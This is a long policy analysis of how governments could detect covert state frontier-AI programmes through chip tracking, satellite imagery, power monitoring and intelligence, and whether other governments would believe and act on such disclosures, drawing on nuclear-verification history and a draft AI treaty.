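Chips are easiest to track when they are new, because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips and that only three firms make the fast memory they need. Chips are harder to track once they are sold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing computing sites. Even an exact count of smuggled chips would not show which buildings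 they went to, or whether a state project got any.

Researchers can reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists no longer published on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar halt would be a weaker clue today, because AI companies already leave much of their research unpublished. But the number of people to watch is small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI.

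Building a single AI model also takes many people, any of whom might talk. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. A state could use a smaller, carefully vetted team, and will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

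Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes were. Nuclear programmes need uranium and reactors or enrichment plants, while AI research needs only chips and data centres, and few chips at first. He cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so reaching the frontier eventually requires a larger site, which somebody might notice.

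Stolen documents can persuade outsiders, but publishing them can reveal the theft. In 2018 Israeli agents took tens of thousands of pages and files about Iran's past nuclear weapons work from a Tehran warehouse, and Netanyahu displayed some of them on television. Iran already knew what was missing, so Israel gave away little by publishing. An agency that had secretly copied files from a laboratory's network could lose its access by publishing them.

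A stolen copy of the finished model would be unusual evidence, because an intelligence agency could let allied scientists run it and measure its abilities themselves. These tests would show that somebody had built the model, but not where or with how much compute, and allies would still need proof of which laboratory it came from.

Intelligence services don't need permission to collect any of this, which is their main advantage over inspectors. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as one of six "layers" that could each check compliance with an AI agreement. The other five are security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than its own work.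 But they say it is unclear how well intelligence would work against AI, and that its findings are "harder for third parties to verify". They rank satellite images lower still, as a supplement that a determined state could get around.

### How large a site could stay hidden

An H100 chip uses about 700 watts. Servers, network equipment and cooling add to this, so Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per chip, or 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips. They conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above that size if nobody is trying to hide them.

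Cooling equipment can reveal a large AI site, but a small one is harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. A building with 10,000 H100s has a floor area of about 2,000 square metres but needs a row of cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

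The 10-megawatt figure comes from one program for classifying satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show whether the program can recognise sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

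A data centre is harder to find if a state hides it on purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think it would be difficult to hide one near the top of that range. They also use the world's chip supply to estimate an upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest and would leave about a million unaccounted for. A secret cluster could hardly be larger than that, and would probably be much smaller, since the missing chips may belong to many ordinary buyers.

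A large data centre's power supply is hard to hide, but a government could easily attribute it to another industry. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines feeding a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, and that burying the lines would be slow and visible. But aluminium smelters and desalination plants have similar lines. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to make sure none had become a data centre. Bitcoin mines could also be mistaken for AI data centres. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some using up to 500 megawatts.

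Putting the chips under the sea would hide them from satellites but would be a poor choice. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculate that 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 megawatts. In a modest current, the waste heat would warm the surface by less than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the hum of the transformers, so they would usually be inside the country's territorial waters.

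But the operators would struggle to keep such a site running. While Meta was training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, and fixing them often means unplugging a part or cleaning a cable by hand. Laying the power cable would also take a specialised ship, and there may be only 20 to 30 of these in the world. Teague and colleagues think a state would find it easier to put its data centre in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where lorries and workers attract no attention.

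Whether a hidden site matters depends on how much compute a forbidden model needs. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues, who propose the lowest of these limits, assume that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that speed a cluster would reach the limits after these times:

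| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1–2 MW | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10–20 MW | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 100–200 MW | under 3 hours | 4 months |

The last column extends their calculation to the higher limit. Under the lower limit, a cluster too small for satellites to recognise could commit a violation in under two weeks. Under the higher one, a violator who wanted results within a year would need tens of thousands of chips, and agencies would have a reasonable chance of finding the site. The lower limit would therefore be harder for any intelligence service to police.

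Developers can also spread the work over several smaller sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart expected that a state breaking an agreement might combine clusters of about 5,000 chips, and they preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. The search gets harder each year because new chips do the same work with less power and in less space.

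### Troops at a border and a data centre

In December 2021 American officials forecast that Russia would attack Ukraine with up to 175,000 troops. Suppose a government announces that another state is using a 200-megawatt data centre to train a model that an international agreement forbids.

Outsiders could check that the data centre and its power supply exist. Commercial satellite pictures, which revealed the Russian build-up, would also show the data centre. Old images would show when construction began, and new ones would show the substation, transmission lines and cooling equipment, from which an engineer could estimate the power supply. Unlike the laboratories on lorries that Iraq was accused of having, the building cannot move, so a visiting inspector would find it where the accuser said it was.

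The building's contents are harder to check because a roof hides the chips, whereas a photograph can clearly show a tank in the open. Pictures of a 200-megawatt site would be consistent with a frontier AI laboratory, a company that rents out ordinary computing or a bitcoin mine. If the site uses H100s, its power supply could support an estimated 100,000 or more of them, but this is the site's maximum capacity and not evidence that anybody has installed them.

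An army also looks different when it is about to attack, as the blood supplies and field hospitals near Ukraine's border showed. But a data centre may have the same cooling towers and use about the same power on the day it starts a forbidden training run as it did the day before.

A power meter inside a data centre could detect whether its chips are training a model or running finished ones. When thousands of chips train one model they work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter that can detect such training when the operator claims to be running only finished models. Within a day, its test detected most operators who tried to disguise a long training run. The best disguise escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93 per cent more compute for the same result. This is a promising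 check where a site's owner has agreed to monitoring, but a foreign agency would first have to get the meter into the building. Even then, it would learn only that training was going on, not whether the model was forbidden.

The accuser would also have to show that the training broke the rules. Anyone could see that marching on Kyiv was an invasion, but whether training exceeds a limit depends on the total computation used, which only the operator's records can show. A site with 100,000 H100s could exceed the strictest proposed limit in an afternoon and then go back to serving customers, and daily satellite photographs would show nothing unusual.

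Finally, the forecast about Ukraine had a deadline, and the invasion confirmed it. A secret AI model might never appear in public. The accused state could finish training it, move it to another site and invite journalists to inspect the original one.

Outsiders could confirm almost everything about the Russian troops except Putin's decision to use them. They could also confirm the data centre's building and roughly how much electricity it could draw, but they would have to trust the accuser about the chips, the training run, its size and its purpose.

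### What officials have already claimed about Chinese AI

American officials have made several public claims about Chinese AI since 2025. In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that the Chinese company DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get chips that the United States bans from export to China. The official pointed to more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in Chinese military procurement records. Researchers could look for some of those records, but the official gave no evidence for the claim about shell companies. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used legally bought H800 chips, not the more powerful H100s.

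Another official, also speaking anonymously to Reuters, made a more specific claim in February 2026. The official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington did not allow it to have, and that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government got this information, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that could reveal the chips, so the absence of such signs would not have counted against the claim. Price's warning about the staged film had the same weakness. China's embassy in Washington objected to the broad use of American export controls but did not address the chips.

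Of these claims, this one is closest to the imaginary data centre, because it includes a rough location and an allegation that somebody hid the hardware. But it does not describe a covert frontier AI programme, because DeepSeek is a private company that publishes its models, and the official did not say the Chinese state was running a hidden project there.

The annual threat assessment that US intelligence agencies published in March 2026 makes the broader claim that China is the strongest competitor to the United States in AI and wants to take the lead by 2030. The Chinese government announced that goal in a public plan in 2017, so anyone can check it. Like earlier editions, the assessment gives the agencies' conclusions without the reports behind them. It does not allege a secret frontier programme.

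The most detailed public claim is a joint warning about distillation from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American computer networks. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* dates it to 8 September 2026. In the warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it, but they do not say that the state ran the campaigns.

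The agencies explain their methods better than the officials who spoke about DeepSeek did. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the patterns they told American companies to look for, including accounts that work around the clock without human pauses, new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once, and groups of accounts that act together. The Chinese companies allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. The American firms can test these claims against their logs. Anthropic had done so in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with those companies, and outsiders could not inspect its logs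 either.

For each company, the agencies list the American models it copied and the abilities it sought, but the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot include no account records or sample queries. Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, or they may have got the dates wrong, but readers have no way to tell.

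They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report on V3 that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

Beijing had already rejected a similar accusation from the White House in April 2026. It could also point out that the companies' alleged offence was mostly breaking American firms' terms of use, and that the agencies themselves describe distillation as a legitimate research technique when it is not abused. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, gave China another argument by warning that the campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies". That states the American interest honestly, but it makes the warning easier to dismiss as commercial.

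No allied agency signed the warning, although in it NSA, CISA and FBI call for a response that includes allied nations. In August 2025 the same three agencies and agencies from a dozen other countries had jointly published a warning about Chinese state-sponsored hackers in telephone networks. Allies had been victims of that hacking and could contribute their own evidence. The distillation campaigns targeted American companies, and no foreign service held those companies' logs, so the lack of allied signatures does not show that allies disbelieved the claim.

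Allied governments did act against DeepSeek, but they did so before the American officials spoke about it and because they were worried about users' data. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked its chatbot, Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads. The governments did not need secret intelligence to learn that DeepSeek stored the data in China, because its privacy policy was public. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally.

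The claims about chips and distillation concern American technology, so American chip makers and AI companies held some of the evidence in their sales records and logs. Even so, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. A secret programme that used Chinese chips and its own data would leave much less evidence in the United States.

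## Would other governments believe a disclosure about a covert AI programme?

If American agencies found a hidden foreign AI programme, they would have to convince governments that could not see most of the evidence. How much an accusation should change a listener's mind depends on how likely she thought it was beforehand, how often the accuser would make it if it were true, and how often if it were false. Chaudoin and Lim's model of war crimes charges combined the last two into one number, the accuser's accuracy. Keeping them separate makes it easier to see where an accusation about AI would be weak.

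### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A minister in a third country thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that another state is secretly building a frontier model. Washington then accuses that state of doing so. She thinks Washington would make the accusation 90 per cent of the time if the programme existed and 30 per cent of the time if it did not. The 30 per cent includes both lies and honest mistakes, such as mistaking a bitcoin mine for an AI data centre.

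In 1,000 hypothetical situations like this one, the programme exists in 100, and Washington makes the accusation in 90 of those. It also makes the accusation in 270 of the 900 where the programme does not exist. Only 90 of the 360 accusations are true, so after hearing one the minister should raise her estimate of the chance that the programme exists from 10 to 25 per cent. She still thinks Washington is probably wrong.

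If she thought Washington would make a false accusation in only 5 per cent of cases where no programme existed, there would be 45 false accusations instead of 270. Then 90 of the 135 accusations would be true, and her belief would rise to 67 per cent. Better detection would help Washington much less. If it caught every real programme but still made false accusations in 30 per cent of cases where none existed, her belief would reach only 27 per cent.

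Now suppose that she distrusts Washington as before, but a shipping record turns up in another country that is ten times likelier to exist if the accusation is true. Say it would appear in half of the true cases and one in twenty of the false ones. It would then accompany 45 of the 90 true accusations and 13.5 of the 270 false ones, so the chance that the accusation is true would be 45 out of 58.5, or 77 per cent. The record has to be independent of Washington's sources, or she would be counting the same evidence twice.

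The table repeats the calculation for a minister who starts at 40 per cent, and for weaker evidence that is twice as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false.

| What the minister hears | Starts at 10% | Starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuser who makes false claims 30% of the time | 25% | 67% |
| Accuser who makes false claims 5% of the time | 67% | 92% |
| The 30% accuser, plus independent evidence twice as likely if the claim is true | 40% | 80% |
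| The 30% accuser, plus independent evidence ten times as likely if the claim is true | 77% | 95% |

The same speech could therefore convince one government but not another, and both could be reasonable. Many governments would probably start out thinking a covert programme unlikely. Scher and colleagues, who want an international agreement partly because they worry about secret projects, wrote in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, though this might change.

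### The accuser is a competitor

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and each would gain if third countries restricted the other's laboratories. If Washington persuaded its allies that China was hiding a frontier programme, they might tighten their controls on chip exports and stop using Chinese models, and some of those customers would switch to American companies. Washington had political interests in Ukraine, but the Russian army was not a commercial rival of American companies. A minister who suspects a commercial motive behind an accusation from either government will expect more false claims, and in the example that expectation accounts for the difference between 25 and 67 per cent.

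Leaving out details to protect a source makes a disclosure harder to believe. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), point out that everybody knows governments have reasons to lie. In a draft chapter of the book, they add that the missing details could have overcome the suspicion of bias. They quote the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks "a reasonable response of the recipient is to suspect that they are being manipulated".

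Other governments would be more likely to believe a disclosure from a state with no AI industry to promote, but most such states lack the means to find a hidden programme. The countries that Carnegie and Carson list as having strong intelligence services include the United States, China, Britain, France and Israel, all of which have AI companies.

An accuser could reduce the suspicion by accepting some risk itself. For example, Washington could offer to let the same inspectors into American data centres, which it would be less likely to do if it were bluffing. American companies would object, with some reason, because inspectors could learn their secrets, a risk that Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal.

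### A building does not reveal its purpose

The evidence that is safe to publish mostly shows capability, so it is rarely ten times more likely to appear if the accusation is true than if it is false. Many innocent countries build large data centres. If the minister expects to find one in every state with a secret programme and in half of the states without one, a photograph of a data centre is only twice as likely if the accusation is true. It would raise her confidence in the accusation from 25 to 40 per cent.

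By 1989 satellites had revealed a building at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site that was six storeys high and about as long as two football fields, but American analysts disagreed about its purpose. Some suggested that it made vinalon, a synthetic fibre similar to nylon. It was in fact a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. According to *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), a chapter from a history of the North Korean nuclear crisis, nobody adequately explained why a fibre factory would stand among heavily protected nuclear plants. The reactors next door were the best clue to what the building was for. An AI data centre may have no such facilities nearby, since it needs only a power line and a data cable.

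An accusation about AI also combines several claims. Suppose the minister is 90 per cent sure that the building is a data centre. If it is, she is 70 per cent sure that it holds enough chips to train a frontier model, and if it does, 40 per cent sure that the state is secretly using them for that. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent for the whole accusation. If photographs and sales records removed all her doubts about the building and the chips, she would still be only 40 per cent sure that the accusation was true.

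She could not learn much from a refusal to admit inspectors either. Carnegie and Carson describe a trade dispute in which the European Union accused South Korea of subsidising its shipbuilders. South Korea withheld its firms' costs, saying rivals would benefit from seeing them, and the EU could not tell whether this was the real reason. When Brazil accused Canada of subsidising its aircraft industry in 1998, Canada even withheld information that could have helped to clear it. AI companies guard their models and training data just as closely, so an innocent government might refuse inspectors nearly as often as a guilty one.

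### No date would settle it

The invasion of Ukraine proved the American warnings right, but other governments might never find out whether a state accused of secretly training a model was doing so. The minister could not then learn how often Washington's claims about hidden AI are false, so she would have no reason to lower her figure of 30 per cent. She might even raise it, because an accuser who does not expect to be caught in an error has less reason to be careful.

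Time would help the accused. Suppose a real programme had a 50 per cent chance of coming to light within a year, through a defector, a leak or the release of a surprisingly capable model. If a year passes and nothing emerges, a minister who thought the accusation 25 per cent likely to be true should lower that estimate to about 14 per cent, even if the programme is still running.

Washington could give other governments something to check by forecasting, for example, that a particular site would double its power supply by June. If the forecast came true, they would have reason to take notice, since it could easily have failed. But the accused government would read the forecast too, and could delay the work or move it elsewhere.

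### Allied trust in American intelligence since 2025

How often listeners expect Washington to make false claims also depends on who governs there. Some allied intelligence services have become more cautious with their American counterparts since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the Dutch have been the most open about it. In April 2025 the Dutch services, the AIVD and the military MIVD, had not reduced their cooperation. DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025) reports that former intelligence officials were worried, but quotes one source who considered cooperation "essential" in some matters.

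By October the services had changed their policy. Their directors, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they now decided case by case what to share and sometimes withheld information. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) quotes Akerboom as being "very alert to the politicisation of intelligence and to human rights violations". The directors said this was the first time events in the United States had directly shaped Dutch intelligence ties. But they would not say what they were withholding, and Odessa Journal's report on the interview adds that they described overall relations as excellent.

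Britain and Colombia also reduced the intelligence they share with the United States, according to *Dutch Reduction of Intel Sharing with U.S.*, an analysis by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics. Both cited international law and the fear of becoming complicit in American actions, and Canada expressed reservations. Just Security links some of these restrictions to American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific that Washington says belong to drug traffickers. In late October 2025 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, travelled to Europe to reassure allies, according to Grey Dynamics' *Netherlands' Reduction of Intel Sharing with U.S. Reflects Larger Trend*.

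This evidence is about what allies send to Washington, so it does not show whether they believe what they receive. A British official who worries that the Americans will use a tip to sink a boat may still trust an American report on Chinese chips. Akerboom's remark about politicisation is more relevant, because a service that thinks American politicians are distorting intelligence should expect more false claims. The closest evidence about belief is how allies responded to the American accusation about China's alleged nuclear test. None has publicly endorsed it, but the evidence was so faint that they might have stayed silent under any president.

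Caution towards Washington could eventually make it easier to confirm an American claim. Akerboom said the war in Ukraine has led a group of northern European services, including those of the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, France, Poland and the Scandinavian countries, to exchange more intelligence and raw data. According to Just Security, the European Commission is also improving its ability to combine information that EU members already hold. If these services had their own sources on a hidden AI programme, they could check an American accusation independently. The public evidence does not show whether they have any.

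### Several governments speaking together

A joint accusation may be more convincing. If a second government, as reliable as Washington in the example, investigates independently and reaches the same conclusion, the minister's belief should rise from 25 to 50 per cent. A third such government would raise it to 75 per cent.

However, governments often repeat each other, as some did over Iraq in 2003. If the second government has only read Washington's report, its signature should leave her belief at 25 per cent. If it would back Washington out of loyalty half the time and otherwise judge for itself, her belief should rise only to 33 per cent. She usually cannot tell whether it judged for itself. The Five Eyes countries share so much intelligence that five signatures might all rest on one intercepted message.

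Each government could instead say which part of the accusation it had confirmed with its own sources, much as the Dutch did over Russia's banned missile in 2018. But the more precisely governments describe what each knows, the more they help the accused state find the leaks.

A government on good terms with both sides would be the most persuasive co-accuser, but it would also have the most to lose by speaking. A government that sells to China and buys American chips might privately agree with the accusation but prefer not to sign it.

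### Panels of cleared experts

Washington could also show the secret evidence to a few outside chip engineers and AI researchers and let them publish their verdict. They would notice mistakes that a minister would miss. For example, they might have questioned the puzzling dates in the American warning about distillation.

However, the accuser would choose the experts and decide what they saw. In September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light over the southern oceans, like that of a nuclear explosion. President Jimmy Carter's White House appointed a panel of scientists and gave them secret data, and in 1980 they concluded that the flash had probably not come from a nuclear explosion. Many intelligence analysts disagreed. Critics suspected that the administration preferred this answer because the main suspects were South Africa and Israel, and a finding against Israel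 would have been awkward.

When South Korea investigated the 2010 sinking of its warship Cheonan, it included experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. The inquiry blamed a North Korean torpedo and displayed recovered parts of it. Russia sent its own investigators and did not endorse the finding, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack without blaming North Korea. A panel investigating a covert AI programme would probably have no evidence as solid as the torpedo parts.

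The evidence may also have come from another country's intelligence service. Services commonly follow a "third party rule", under which they cannot pass on what a partner has shared without the partner's permission. If the best information on a hidden data centre came from Japanese intelligence, the United States would have to ask Japan before showing it to any panel.

### Giving the evidence to an international body

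Carnegie and Carson propose that governments give secret evidence to an international organisation that can protect it. Their argument starts from the disclosure dilemma. By their definition, a state faces this dilemma only if releasing its information would both help to incriminate a rule-breaker and let others adapt in ways that harm the state.

Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, and Serbian leaders then had the graves dug up and the remains scattered. Even the public disclosures about Cuba, which included Kennedy's U-2 photographs, impaired American intelligence collection, according to a 1963 CIA damage assessment. Another American memorandum from that year, quoted by Carnegie and Carson, predicted that the Soviets would "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

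They think that showing the evidence only to friendly governments usually persuades too few states. Washington might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but it might need the votes of Ghana and Estonia to get a decision from the IAEA's board. States therefore often withhold what they know. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicising this would help other governments stop and punish Pakistan, but they still withheld it.

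An organisation with what Carnegie and Carson call a "confidentiality system" gives states another choice besides silence and publicity. It works in three stages:

1. A state gives its secret evidence to a few authorised staff, who store it securely.
2. The staff check whether the evidence is sound.
3. The organisation publishes its conclusion and keeps the sensitive details to itself.

For this to work, the organisation must be able to prevent leaks and have a reputation for impartial, technical judgement. Imperfect protection can be enough. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its systems, but the systems still kept out nearly everybody else. A state will share its evidence when it expects to gain more than it risks, so an organisation can get more intelligence just by lowering the risk.

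The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia is one of their examples. Washington helped set up and fund the tribunal in the 1990s but would not give it intelligence linking senior leaders to the atrocities. After the tribunal developed rules to protect confidential evidence, American officials began to share more, and their intelligence helped prosecutors indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević.

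In the worked example, such a body could see the persuasive evidence that Washington would never publish. It would also have no AI industry of its own, so the minister might expect it to make false claims 5 per cent of the time instead of 30.

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that states would still choose what to submit. Washington could submit everything it had on China and nothing about an ally, and the body's conclusions could then be accurate but one-sided. The process would also be hard for the public to scrutinise. But in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that the usual alternative, publicising violations, can weaken a rule by showing how often states break it.

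### The atomic agency in North Korea

The IAEA can do little to find undeclared nuclear sites by itself and relies on member states to tell it about them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, Washington's unwillingness to share intelligence was a critical reason the agency missed Iraq's bomb programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

The next big test was North Korea, where an American satellite had spotted the foundations of a 5-megawatt reactor in 1980. In 1985 North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to accept inspections within 18 months. The agency sent it the wrong form of agreement, and nobody noticed until the 18 months were up. After further delays, inspectors arrived in 1992. North Korea told them that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams. But when the agency analysed samples from the plant, it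 found signs that North Korea had done so several times.

The United States had also photographed two sites where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste that could have shown how much plutonium it had made. In February 1993 the agency's board saw the American pictures in a closed session and called for a special inspection of the sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. In April the board voted 28 to 2 to report North Korea to the Security Council.

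The agency's own samples mattered greatly because its inspectors had collected them and they contradicted North Korea's declaration. Without them, the photographs would have been another American accusation. The Arms Control Association judges that the inspections did more than American satellite pictures to reduce uncertainty about North Korea's nuclear past. Inspectors still did not get into the two waste sites, and North Korea accused the agency of serving Washington.

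An AI body would find it harder to collect this kind of independent evidence. It would need to check how operators had used their chips. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed for verifying AI agreements needed years of further research.

Some statistical evidence suggests that better secrecy helps. According to a summary by PoliSciData, *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019), a study of intelligence disclosures about nuclear programmes, found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons in secret. The IAEA also gained other powers in the 1990s, including wider inspection rights under a 1997 model agreement, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from secrecy.

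Relying on members' intelligence can also damage an inspectorate. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements but risky for both the agencies that supply the intelligence and the organisations that receive it. The IAEA asked Iran about documents from member states that described suspected nuclear weapons work, but the suppliers did not let it give Iran copies of all of them. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not examine the originals. A state accused of running a secret AI programme could raise the same objections, and some governments would find them reasonable.

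### A draft for AI

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed plan for doing this with AI, a draft agreement, in November 2025. The institute is an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs above a set size and rely heavily on its members' intelligence services.

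Members would use their own satellites, intercepts and cyber capabilities to watch one another, and would send what they found to an "Information Consolidation" division inside a new international technical body. They would promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring or hide their activities from it. The draft does not oblige anyone to spy, but Scher and colleagues think governments would do so anyway because they would see superintelligence as a grave threat to their security. People who reported violations would get legal protection and, if they needed it, asylum.

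A member with credible information about a suspicious site could ask for a "challenge inspection". The request would go to an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. If both agreed, the country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected country and the requesting country would have to approve the inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

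This might work well against a hidden programme in a third country, where Washington and Beijing would both want to know the truth, but it would work badly against one in the United States or China, because either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty makes inspections much harder to block, because they go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against them.

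The draft would also do little for a government worried about its sources. The technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If Japan reported a secret Chinese data centre on the word of someone who worked there, the body would have to give Japan's report to China. Scher and colleagues promise elsewhere in the draft to keep informants' identities secret, but it is hard to see how the body could follow both rules. They require full access because they expect Washington and Beijing each to trust only its own analysis. This arrangement is almost the opposite of the vault that Carnegie and Carson recommend.

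No such body exists, and the IAEA has no authority over data centres. Scher and colleagues write that governments do not yet have the political will to create such a body, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence and transparency. For now, a government that discovered a covert AI programme could publish its evidence, share it with a few friendly governments or keep it secret.

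## Would belief turn into a coalition, and what else could disclosure set off?

If other governments believed an accusation that a state was secretly building frontier AI, they would still have to decide what to do about it. Most of the available measures would cost them money or expose their own secrets.

### What members would have to do

An accuser would probably ask for some of the measures in this table.

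| Measure | What members would do | Who would pay most | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Stop selling advanced chips and chip-making machines, and stop renting out computing power | Suppliers in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Any country with a supplier nobody can replace |
| Sanctions | Restrict trade and finance with the accused state | Its main trading partners | A permanent member of the UN Security Council, or a single EU member in the case of EU sanctions |
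| Inspections | Demand access to a named site, and perhaps open their own sites in return | The accused state, and members with AI companies | The accused state |
| Joint limits | Cap their own training runs too | AI companies and their customers in every member state | The United States or China |

Scher and colleagues include all four in their draft agreement, and the joint limits would be strict. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so members would have to forbid their own companies to train models as large as some that were already public in 2025. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000, outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking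 secrets to inspectors and hurt industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, but a government that only wanted to stop a rival's secret project might not accept them.

Limits would also have to cover nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

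Chip controls are the easiest of the four to imagine because they already exist. The United States sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of that equipment, agreed to similar measures in January 2023. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch rules in September. So three friendly governments, with no emergency to hurry them, took most of a year to put the controls in place.

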